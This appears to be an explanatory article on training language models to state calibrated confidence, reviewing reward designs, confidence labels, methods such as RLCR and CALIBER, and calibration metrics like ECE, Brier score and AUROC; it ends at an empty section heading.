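# Training language models to state calibrated confidence and explain it

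## Why a language model's stated confidence needs training

A language model's stated confidence is the probability it gives in its output, such as "80%", that its answer is correct. This number is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. A reader can then rely on the high-confidence answers and take the doubtful ones to an expert. Language models do not reliably state calibrated confidence by default, so researchers have tried to train them to do so, and often to add a rationale that explains why they are sure or unsure.

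*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) includes a model's complete output for a question about who received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The output starts with reasoning that the award is named after a pioneer of ocean optics and that finding the winner would require checking the society's website or another reliable source. It then gives an answer, Dr. David W. Schiedek, and a rationale for its confidence. The rationale is that the answer is uncertain because reliable sources give no information on the 2018 winner, perhaps nobody received the award that year, and Schiedek is not a well-known figure in oceanography. The output ends with a stated confidence of 0.25.

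The answer is wrong; the winner was Annick Bricaud. The rationale is also odd, since nothing in the output suggests that the model consulted any source. Still, a reader who saw the stated confidence of 0.25 would have known to check the answer. Damani and colleagues trained this model, a version of the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, with a reward that depends on both the answer and the stated confidence. A second version, which they trained on correctness alone, wrongly named Laurence C. Smith with a confidence of 100 out of 100, and the original model wrongly named Lisa Levin with a confidence of 0.95.

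### How a model comes to write the number

In pretraining, a language model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. It assigns a probability to every possible next token and writes by repeatedly sampling from those probabilities. It produces a stated confidence such as "0.25" in the same way as an answer such as "Schiedek". Human writing contains many phrases like "I'm 95% sure", but they describe what the writer knew and carry no information about how often this model gets a given kind of question right.

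Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, each pairing a prompt with the output the developer wants. To teach confidence this way, the developer needs target numbers, which Lin and colleagues (2022) took from GPT-3's measured accuracy. The choice of targets affects the confidence the model states after training. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4.1-mini tended to cluster its numbers around a few target values after fine-tuning, so the researchers added noise to the targets to spread the model's numbers out.

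In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own outputs, so it needs no target outputs. A program gives each output a score, called the reward, and training makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train ChatGPT and other chat models, the reward approximates human preferences. In training on mathematics or factual questions, the reward usually comes from a grader, a program or model that marks the answer right or wrong.

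Most of this training uses one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network to predict the expected reward, then makes an output more likely if its actual reward is higher than predicted and less likely if it is lower. It also limits how much a single update can change the model, so that a few lucky samples do not have too much effect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares each output's reward with the group's average, so it needs no second network. Damani and colleagues use GRPO with 32 outputs per question.

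### The indifference of a correctness-only reward

The standard reward for this kind of training is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Write p for the true probability that the answer is correct, c for the stated confidence, f(c) for the reward if the answer is right and g(c) for the reward if it is wrong. Under a correctness-only reward f(c) = 1 and g(c) = 0 for every c, so the expected reward is

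p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

When an answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, the model's stated confidence does not affect its reward. Suppose the model can do no better than pick one of ten equally plausible names, so that p = 0.1. The guess earns 0.1 on average, whether the model states an honest 10% confidence or 99%. A refusal earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing is the better policy whenever the model has any chance of being right. Mehul Damani says in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* that "the model naturally learns to guess when it is unsure."

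Reinforcement learning relies on differences in reward, and the stated confidence doesn't affect the reward. If GRPO samples four outputs, two right and two wrong, the average reward is 0.5. The right ones score 0.5 above it and the wrong ones 0.5 below, whatever confidence they state. Over many samples, the updates to the stated confidence for any given answer cancel out. The confidence the model ends up stating is a by-product of how training changes the rest of its text.

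Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward for correctness only, using 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. They then prompted the trained model to state its confidence, which it had never had to do in training, and almost all the values fell between 0.9 and 1. Its expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) was 0.37, equal to its error rate. A model that always stated 100% confidence would have the same ECE at that accuracy. On six other datasets, the trained model's accuracy was 53.9% and its ECE was 0.46, again equal to its error rate.

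After ordinary reinforcement learning, a model's stated confidence is better described as untrained than as damaged. Published summaries, such as Isha Puri's statement to MIT EECS that this training "actively hurts" calibration, are a little too simple. Expected calibration error (ECE) did rise on the six datasets other than HotpotQA, from 0.40 to 0.46. On HotpotQA itself, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because accuracy rose towards the model's stated confidence, which hardly changed. With a newer model, Qwen3-8B, Damani and colleagues found almost no change in ECE on HotpotQA (0.34 to 0.36) or elsewhere (0.28 to 0.29).

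### Other figures that go by the name of confidence

A model states its confidence as text, but researchers can also estimate its confidence without asking it to state one. They can use the probability that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. They can fit a probe, a small linear model that predicts correctness from the hidden state, the internal array of numbers the model uses to compute its next token. They can also train a classifier, a separate model that takes the question and the answer and estimates whether the answer is right. Damani and colleagues tried all of these on the same correctness-only model. The table gives ECE, where lower is better, and AUROC, which measures how well the confidence figures separate right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It includes one of the two classifiers they trained.

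| Source of the figure | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, six other datasets | AUROC, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Probe on the hidden state | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |

The token probabilities are far too high because the model has already settled on an answer in its reasoning by the time it writes the answer out, so it is nearly certain to write those tokens. Yet on HotpotQA they separate right answers from wrong ones better than anything else in the table. The model's computations therefore contain some signal about correctness that is absent from its stated confidence, which is a reason to think training could help.

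A classifier does much better than the written number, but the written number is still useful, partly because it is easier to get. The classifier is a second language model of the same size that has to run on every answer, and the probe and the token probabilities require access to internals that companies with closed models usually do not give. The model writes the number with its answer, in a form that any user can read, and can add a rationale.

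### From token probabilities to asking for a number

The early work was mostly about token probabilities. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied models of up to 52 billion parameters at Anthropic. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities that the largest models put on the letters were well calibrated. Without letters, the probability spreads over different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington". Kadavath and colleagues also tested two other ways to measure confidence, neither of which had the model write a number. For open questions, they had the model propose an answer and then judge it as true or false, and they used the probability of "True" as the confidence. They also trained an added output layer to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer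 correctly. This worked well on the kinds of questions used in training, but calibration was poor on new kinds.

Kadavath and colleagues also noticed that their RLHF models looked miscalibrated, though simply rescaling the probabilities mostly fixed this. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 raised the same concern, and later papers cite it for the view that post-training (everything after pretraining) erodes calibration. The evidence since then is mixed, and post-training doesn't seem to affect calibration in one consistent way. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) describes how ordinary pretraining produces calibration over the meanings of answers and how post-training can break it. But in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), post-trained Qwen3 models had lower ECE and higher AUROC than their pretrained versions, at every size and by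 all three methods tested.

If RLHF had made a model's probabilities unreliable, one could still ask the model to state its confidence. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, prompted ChatGPT, GPT-4, two Claude models and Llama-2-70B-Chat to write a probability next to each answer, with no further training. For comparison, they sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common answer as the confidence. On TriviaQA's trivia questions, ChatGPT's written probabilities had an ECE of 0.068, against 0.140 for the sampled shares; for GPT-4 the figures were 0.024 and 0.078. Asking for several candidate answers, each with a probability, often improved calibration further, but asking the model to reason first did not.

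Those are good numbers for a method that adds only one sentence to the prompt, but they are the best case. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, ChatGPT's written confidence had an ECE of 0.389, and Claude 1 did slightly worse when asked for its confidence than when its confidence was estimated by sampling answers. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Miao Xiong and colleagues, 2023) tested prompting more broadly. According to the summary in *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), it found that many models overstate their certainty across a wide variety of tasks, whether or not they are right.

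### Whether reasoning models are better calibrated

Reasoning models might do better because they write out a long chain of thought before they answer, which could reveal a problem along the way. Two studies from 2025 tested this on some of the same models and reached different conclusions.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with their non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets. The reasoning model was better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.129 and put more than 80% of its answers in the confidence bins around 85% and 95%. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which starts from the same base model and was trained to imitate the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1, had an ECE of 0.042 at nearly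 the same accuracy. Yoon and colleagues attribute the gain to the way reasoning models explore alternatives and backtrack. When they removed those parts from the reasoning text and kept only the steps that led directly to the answer, ECE rose to 0.161.

Zeng and colleagues tested the same pair of models. The reasoning model was much better calibrated on competition mathematics, with an ECE of 0.240 against 0.752 for the other model, and it was also better calibrated on science questions. It was worse calibrated on SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts, with an ECE of 0.702 against 0.623.

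The difficulty of the questions is part of the explanation. Yoon and colleagues report that R1-Distill rarely states a confidence below 55%. Such a model can appear almost perfectly calibrated on TriviaQA, where it is right 73% of the time, but will appear very badly calibrated on SimpleQA, where it is right about 7% of the time. This explains why its error is large, but not why it is larger than the ordinary model's. The ordinary model also refused more often. Across SimpleQA and a second factual set, FreshQA, it left 2,492 questions unattempted, while R1-Distill left only 76. Zeng and colleagues calculate ECE on attempted questions alone, so the ordinary model avoided a penalty on many questions it would probably have got wrong. Of the extra questions that R1-Distill attempted, it answered 3.7% correctly. But even on the questions that both models attempted, R1-Distill's ECE was higher,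 0.640 against 0.591, so refusals don't fully explain the difference.

Size seems to matter as well. The full DeepSeek-R1 had a lower ECE than DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart, on every dataset Zeng and colleagues used, including SimpleQA (0.324 against 0.515). Long reasoning probably improves the calibration of stated confidence when thinking can expose a mistake. When the answer is a fact that the model either knows or doesn't, the benefit seems unreliable in small models and incomplete in large ones, since R1's ECE on SimpleQA still means an average gap of 32 percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy.

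Newer models still state poorly calibrated confidence. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tests GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek-V3.2 on tasks such as rating the emotional tone of a text or the humour of a headline. On three of those tasks, the calibration errors of their stated confidence ranged from 0.27 to 0.67. A curve fitted afterwards to labelled examples, which converts each stated number into a more accurate one, reduced the errors to 0.035 or less. That may be enough for a single fixed task, but fitting the curve requires labelled answers from the task at hand. The curve also can't separate right answers from wrong ones when the model gives both the same confidence. If the model writes 95% beside each, both get the same new number, so the model itself has to state different numbers to distinguish them.

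## What a stated confidence is a probability of

To train a model to state its confidence in each answer, a developer needs a label for each training example, and the right label depends on what the number means. "I'm 70% sure" can mean four things: that the model's answer has a 70% chance of being correct, that the model has a 70% chance of solving the question if it tries, that it has a 70% chance of giving the same answer if asked again, or that an event outside the model, such as a rise in interest rates, has a 70% chance of happening.

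In the table, x is the question, z is the model's reasoning, a is the answer it gave, and a′ is a new answer sampled from the same model.

| What the number is a probability of | As a conditional probability | Label for training |
|---|---|---|
| This answer is correct | P(a is correct, given x, z and a) | 1 or 0 from a grader |
| The model would solve this question | P(a′ is correct, given x) | Share of sampled answers that are correct |
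| The model would repeat this answer | P(a′ means the same as a, given x and a) | Share of sampled answers that agree with a |
| An event will happen | P(event, given what is known now) | 1 or 0 once the outcome is known |

Only the label for repetition can be made without an answer key, so it is easy to obtain. The label for an event takes the longest to get because nobody can grade a forecast until the outcome is known. Researchers have still trained models on real forecasts using these labels.

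Kadavath and colleagues distinguished the probability that an answer is correct from the probability that the model will answer a question correctly. The correctness of an answer is a fact about the world, even if the model wrote the answer, while the model's chance of success also depends on what the model knows. To test how much a model's predictions reflect its own knowledge, they took two models of the same size with different pretraining data and trained each to predict its own success on trivia questions. On questions that only model A answered correctly, A's average prediction was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On questions that only B answered correctly, A's average was 0.408 and B's was 0.477. The predictions did reflect some knowledge specific to each model, but each model's average was only about six percentage points higher on the questions it alone answered correctly than on those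 only the other did.

### The same wrong answer, seventy times

Suppose a developer samples 100 answers to one question, and 70 give the same wrong answer, 20 give the right one and 10 give other wrong ones. The most common answer has a self-consistency (the share of samples that agree on it) of 0.70, but its correctness is 0, and the model's chance of solving the question is 0.20. If the question is about a future event, 70 matching answers also don't mean that the event has a 70% chance of happening. A model trained to predict its self-consistency would learn to state 70% confidence in the wrong answer, because that matches its training label exactly.

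On hard questions, a model's samples often agree on a wrong answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. At least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of the sets, and in those sets the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. For the smaller GPT-4.1-mini on the same questions, the error rate at that level of agreement was 36%. GPT-4.1's samples agreed more than the smaller model's but were no more accurate. The samples came from 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who wrote their own prompts and did not log the exact model versions. Ding then ran a smaller test with one prompt and known versions, and GPT-4.1 again showed more agreement at equal accuracy.

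Models make the same kind of error on easier questions. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions and drew three more samples for each question. One model answered nine questions wrong, and on four of those all three samples agreed with the original answer. The other answered eight wrong, and all three samples agreed with the original answer on two.

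Agreement is still evidence of correctness. The two correlated positively in all twelve of Ding's combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. But a developer who uses the raw agreement share as the probability that an answer is correct will sometimes get a badly wrong estimate.

### How a settled answer can have a probability

The probability a model states is relative to the information it has. The popular answer in the example is wrong, so someone with the answer key should give it a probability of 0, but a model without the key can give it a higher probability without making a mistake. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, call uncertainty about whether a claim is true epistemic uncertainty, and distinguish it from uncertainty about which words come next.

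Suppose we collect all the answers that look alike based on the information available to the model, meaning answers to similar questions with similar doubts in the reasoning. If 70% of them are right, the calibrated confidence for each is 0.7, even though each answer is either right or wrong. For GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers on GPQA, someone who knew only the level of agreement should state a confidence of about 52%.

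Sometimes the information a model lacks is a fact. Kadavath and colleagues asked a 52-billion-parameter model which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and it predicted an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. When they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the prediction rose to 78%, although the right answer was Idaho both times.

A model can also have all the information it needs to answer a question but not yet have done the computation. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a problem that asks how many ways there are to join 20 points on a circle in pairs with 10 chords that don't cross. The answer, 16,796, follows from the question, and in standard probability theory a mathematical truth always has probability 1. The model stated a confidence of 30% before reasoning. It then worked out that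 the answer was the tenth number in the Catalan sequence, computed it and stated 70%. Both confidences could be calibrated if the model correctly answers 30% of the problems that look like this one at first sight, and 70% of its finished solutions that look like this one are correct.

### Labels from similar questions

Lin and colleagues calculated each confidence label from a group of similar questions. They wrote CalibratedMath, a set of 21 arithmetic tasks split into sub-tasks by number of digits and number format. For each addition or subtraction sub-task, they had the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 answer 100 random questions and used the share it got right as the label for all 100. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 examples, each containing a question, GPT-3's own answer and the label.

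This label is an estimate of P(correct, given the type of question), so it doesn't reflect differences between questions of the same type. Lin and colleagues point out that the label for "10 × 10 = 100" could be low, because GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong. Computing the label also requires a list of question types. A program that generates arithmetic problems provides one automatically, but nobody has such a list for the questions people ask a chatbot.

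Lin and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model on two other kinds of problem and compared it with a baseline that always states the same confidence, chosen to score best on the training set. One test used questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 208. GPT-3's median accuracy was 65% on these questions and 21% on the training tasks, so a calibrated model had to state higher confidence. The fine-tuned model did, but not by enough. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), was 0.220, against 0.341 for the baseline; lower is better. The other test used multiplication and division. The model's Brier score there was 0.155 against the baseline's 0.153, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.190 for the model and 0.085 for the baseline. Lin and colleagues say the model generalises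 reasonably well to both sets. That seems fair for the first set but generous for the second, where the baseline had an advantage because the difficulty had changed little from the training set.

### Labels from repeated samples

A developer who samples many answers to the same question gets a label for that question alone and doesn't need a list of question types. The label's meaning depends on whether the developer counts the samples that agree or those that are correct.

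Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, used both counts. For more than 560,000 factual questions, they drew 20 samples each and measured the share that agreed with the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable next token. They trained the model to predict that share, then trained it further on only 1,000 questions with the share of correct answers as the label. This achieved about 98% of the performance they got by grading answers to all 560,000 questions. So a model seems to learn most of what it needs to identify its unreliable answers from agreement, and a little grading corrects the scale. Grading can't correct every case like the seventy wrong answers, though, because it only helps if the question resembles others where the popular answer was wrong. The confidence in this study also came from an added output layer that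 reads the question, so the results don't show whether a model can learn to express that confidence in writing.

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, directly on the confidence number it writes. Before training, the model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions, and its confidence was close to chance at separating correct answers from incorrect ones (AUROC 0.554). Cacioli drew ten samples for each of 2,000 questions and set the target confidence by how many were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Following a publicly preregistered plan, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was correct, so that the model would not learn wrong answers.

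The registered experiment failed. AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed almost every question with a low target, including every case where the model repeats a wrong answer. Nearly all the remaining targets were 95%, and the model learned to write 95% regardless of the question.

Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the registered plan. AUROC on new trivia questions reached 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers, but with the targets shuffled among the questions, stayed at 0.501, so the gain came from the targets. But the new model almost always stated either 5% or 95%. Answers it gave 5% were right 22.3% of the time, and answers it gave 95% were right 77.1% of the time, so both numbers were off by about 17 or 18 points. Accuracy again fell, to 49.7%. The ten-sample counts had mostly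 been 0 or 10, which may explain why the model learned only two values. The result comes from one model and one training run.

The study's title refers to self-consistency, but its labels are based on how many samples are correct. With the filter on, this made little difference because the most common answer was always correct, so samples that agreed on it were correct too. With the filter off, 729 questions with no correct samples were included with a label of 5%, including any where all ten samples agreed on the same wrong answer. Assigning that label requires an answer key. The improvement with the filter off therefore supports training on the model's chance of solving the question, but doesn't show whether training on agreement alone would have worked. SaySelf, a 2024 method that trains models to give rationales as well as confidence numbers, also builds its labels from clusters of sampled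 answers. Self-consistency can also be used to test whether a model's stated confidence reflects its own uncertainty. For that purpose, the measure isn't flawed if it assigns high confidence to a wrong answer.

### The outcome of a single answer

The simplest label is the grader's verdict on the one answer the model gave, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. No single example has a target of 70%, so the model learns to state 70% from the average penalty over many examples. Suppose 70 out of 100 similar answers are right and the penalty is the squared difference between confidence and outcome. Stating 0.7 every time gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Stating 1 gives 0.30, and stating 0.5 gives 0.25.

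In the example of the 100 samples, this label is 0 for each of the seventy popular answers and 1 for each of the twenty right ones. The share of correct samples would give every sample the label 0.20. The share is less noisy than a single verdict, but training on it does not reward a model for distinguishing right answers to a question from wrong ones.

### CALIBER: one confidence before reasoning and one after

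Finlay and colleagues, at the AI company Cohere's research lab, argue that the choice of label should depend on when the model states its confidence. Before reasoning, the model has seen only the question, so it can at best estimate its chance of answering correctly, and the matching label is the share of its sampled answers that are correct. After answering, it can take its reasoning into account, and the matching label is whether that answer is correct. Even without such training, *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found better calibration and discrimination when models stated their confidence after answering rather than before. This held in nearly every setting it tested, though the gains were mostly modest and were largest in mathematics.

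CALIBER trains a model to write both numbers in one output. For each question the model produces 32 outputs. Write s for the share of them that are correct, y for the verdict on one output (1 or 0), and c₁ and c₂ for the confidence that output states before and after reasoning. Its reward is

y + (1 if the format is valid) + [1 − (c₁ − s)²] + [1 − (c₂ − y)²].

The reward for correctness is there because a model could otherwise earn a high calibration reward by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

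Training on all of this at once did not work. The algorithm is a version of GRPO, and the outputs it compares all share the target s. If they also state similar values of c₁, their rewards for c₁ barely differ, and the much larger differences in the other rewards outweigh them. As a result, c₁ collapsed to a handful of values. Finlay and colleagues therefore began with a warm-up that rewarded only c₁ and the format, for 400 of the 500 training steps in a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 of the 500 in a 30-billion-parameter one.

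They trained on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers and compared CALIBER with four methods that state a single confidence. One is RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the method Damani and colleagues used for the Jerlov Award model. Methods with names ending in "-lite" are simplified versions of other published methods, and they keep the original's position of the confidence and choice of label. The results below are for held-out problems of the same kind, and CALIBER's results use the confidence it states after reasoning.

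| Method | Confidence and its label | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only reward | No training of the number | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| RLCR | After; verdict on this answer | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| COREA-lite | After; share correct | 0.079 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.787 |
| CoCA-lite | Before; share correct | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
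| DCPO-lite | After; average of the two labels | 0.059 | 0.780 | 0.027 | 0.811 |
| CALIBER | Before and after; matched labels | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

At 7B, CALIBER's ECE is less than half that of the next best method. At 30B, the leading methods are too close to rank, especially because Finlay and colleagues report no error bars and chose each method's checkpoint using these same problems. CALIBER's accuracy was 78.0% at 7B and 81.7% at 30B, slightly below the 78.9% and 83.3% of the models trained on correctness alone.

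COREA-lite trains the confidence stated after the answer on the share of samples that are correct. In theory, this should weaken its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, yet its AUROC is higher than RLCR's at 7B and only slightly lower at 30B. A likely reason is that AUROC pools answers to many questions. If a model gets most questions right in either nearly all samples or almost none, knowing which questions are hard is enough to separate most right answers from wrong ones.

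CALIBER's advantage in calibration was clearer on question sets it had not trained on. At 7B its ECE was 0.093 on GPQA, 0.082 on TriviaQA and 0.296 on SimpleQA, compared with 0.127, 0.121 and 0.464 for the best single-confidence method on each set. At 30B it was far ahead on GPQA (0.025 against 0.090), barely ahead on TriviaQA (0.111 against 0.119) and behind on SimpleQA (0.399 against 0.374). Calibration was still poor on SimpleQA, where both models answered only about 5% of the questions correctly.

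Finlay and colleagues tested whether the matching of labels mattered by training a version with the two labels swapped. On the mathematics problems, the swapped version did slightly better at 7B (ECE of 0.024 against 0.028) and much worse at 30B (0.087 against 0.022). On the other three sets, it had a higher ECE at both sizes. This is the best evidence for their argument, but the labels weren't the only difference between the versions. The swapped version had a 400-step warm-up that also rewarded correct answers, while CALIBER's warm-up didn't reward them and lasted only 100 steps at 30B.

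Finlay and colleagues suggest that CALIBER does well on unfamiliar questions because the early number makes the model estimate a question's difficulty before it commits to an approach. The 7B model's early numbers fit this explanation fairly well. On the mathematics problems they averaged 0.785 before right answers and 0.626 before wrong ones, and on SimpleQA they fell to around 0.4. The 30B model's early numbers do not fit. They averaged 0.936 before right answers and 0.912 before wrong ones in mathematics, and 0.878 and 0.876 on SimpleQA, where the model answered only 5% of the questions correctly. The 30B model has not learned to estimate its chance of success, so the good calibration of its later number on GPQA must have some other cause.

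## Calibration and how it is measured

A model's stated confidence is perfectly calibrated if, for every number c that the model states, a share c of the answers with that number are correct:

P(correct, given a stated confidence of c) = c.

Calibration differs from accuracy, which is the share of answers that are correct, and from discrimination, which is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that gets 5% of its answers right and states 5% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its accuracy is very low and its stated confidence doesn't help anyone identify which answers are right.

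### Three models that each get 60 answers right

Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 60 right. Model A states a confidence of 0.6 every time. Model B states 0.9 on 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 0.3 on the other 50, of which 15 are right. Model C states 0.95 every time. The table gives their scores on three common measures. Lower is better for ECE and the Brier score, and higher is better for AUROC.

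| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 on every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.9 on 50 answers, 0.3 on 50 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.95 on every answer | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

Perfectly calibrated confidence can still carry no information about individual answers. Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but A gives every answer the same confidence, so a reader cannot use it to choose between answers. B's confidence is far more useful because a reader who relies only on the answers it gives 0.9 will be right 90% of the time.

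To calculate ECE, researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence. Damani and colleagues use ten bins. In each bin they take the gap between the average stated confidence and the accuracy, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − average confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k and N is the total. All of model C's answers fall in one bin, so its ECE is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35.

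AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The curve plots the share of right answers above each possible confidence cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it. Model B has 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, which makes 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 1,575 of them the right answer has a confidence of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.3, and in another 750 the two are tied. AUROC is therefore (1,575 + 375) / 2,400 = 0.8125. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them would not change it.

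With y as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula for the Brier score is

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

It depends on both calibration and discrimination, which is why it ranks B above A although their ECE is the same.

### The three parts of the Brier score

If we group the answers by the exact confidence stated, the Brier score splits into three terms. Write cₖ for the confidence in group k, oₖ for the share of that group's answers that are correct, and ō for the accuracy on all answers. Then

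Brier score = Σ (nₖ / N)(cₖ − oₖ)² − Σ (nₖ / N)(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

The calibration term, (cₖ − oₖ)² averaged over the answers, is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model. The resolution term, which improves the model's score, is large if accuracy differs a lot between the groups. The base-rate term, ō(1 − ō), depends only on accuracy. It is the score of a model that always states its overall accuracy, as model A does.

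With 60 right answers out of 100, the base-rate term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three models. Model A's calibration and resolution terms are both zero, so its Brier score is 0.24. Model B's two groups have accuracies of 0.9 and 0.3, each 0.3 away from the overall 0.6, so its resolution is 0.3² = 0.09 and its Brier score is 0.24 − 0.09 = 0.15. Model C has zero resolution and a calibration term of 0.35² = 0.1225, so its Brier score is 0.24 + 0.1225 = 0.3625.

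This split makes published scores easier to interpret. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) compared a model's stated probability of resolving open conjectures in geometric analysis with its actual success. Across the 87 problems in the main analysis, the model's average stated probability was 62%, but it solved nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time. Its ECE was 0.513, but its AUROC was 0.714, so the model was usually more confident about the problems it went on to solve.

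The study groups the 87 problems into five bands of stated probability, which give a calibration term of about 0.267, a resolution of 0.010 and a base-rate term of 0.093. Overconfidence accounts for most of the bad score. The resolution is only about a tenth of the 0.093 that perfect forecasts would have achieved, so the model looks worse by this measure than by AUROC. The ranking still had some value, since the model solved three of the nine problems to which it gave at least 80%, and three of the 61 to which it gave less than 70%. Someone who could make only a few attempts would have done well to start with the problems given the highest probabilities, though nine successes overall are too few to measure the benefit precisely.

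The same arithmetic applies to the confidence estimates that Damani and colleagues took from their correctness-only model. The model got 63% of the HotpotQA questions right, so always stating 63% would have given a Brier score of 0.233. The separate classifier scored 0.22, slightly better, and the probe scored 0.24, slightly worse, despite its respectable ECE. The token probabilities scored 0.36 despite their high AUROC, and the model's stated confidence scored 0.37. On the six other datasets, none of these estimates beat the 0.25 from always stating 50%.

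A curve fitted to labelled answers could lower the token probabilities to realistic levels, but it couldn't help model A, which has only one number to convert. Fitting can also make scores less informative. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), which compares ways to estimate confidence, some methods used labelled answers to flatten their scores, which brought their ECE near zero. The paper calls those values degenerate and doesn't highlight the best ECE in the tables where they appear.

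### Why absolute error favours overconfidence

The mean absolute error, which averages the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, |cᵢ − yᵢ|, without squaring it, gives the wrong ranking. Model A, which is perfectly calibrated, scores 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. A model with the same answers that always states 1.0 scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40. Lower is better, so the second model appears better even though it states full confidence in the 40% of its answers that are wrong. Model C also scores better than A, at 0.41.

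The reason is that the expected absolute error is a straight line in the stated confidence. If the true probability of being correct is p, then

p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c = p + (1 − 2p)c.

Mean absolute error is lowest at c = 1 when p is above one half and at c = 0 when p is below one half. A model therefore minimizes it by rounding every probability to 0 or 1, which loses the information that the number should convey. Model B could lower its mean absolute error from 0.30 to 0.20 by stating 1 instead of 0.9 and 0 instead of 0.3.

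Some training rewards still use absolute differences. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, describe another 2026 method whose reward is the negated absolute difference between the stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. They point out that this reward doesn't necessarily give the model an incentive to be well calibrated. Smoothing probably lessens the problem, because the target is no longer always 0 or 1. But the model then maximizes its expected reward by stating the median of the target, which can differ from the average.

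ECE and mean absolute error both use absolute differences. ECE averages the outcomes in each bin before comparing them with the confidence, so a right answer and a wrong one in the same bin can offset each other, while mean absolute error compares each answer separately. The formula behind any published "ECE", including SaySelf's, is therefore worth checking before comparing the figure with another.

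### How bins and sample size change ECE

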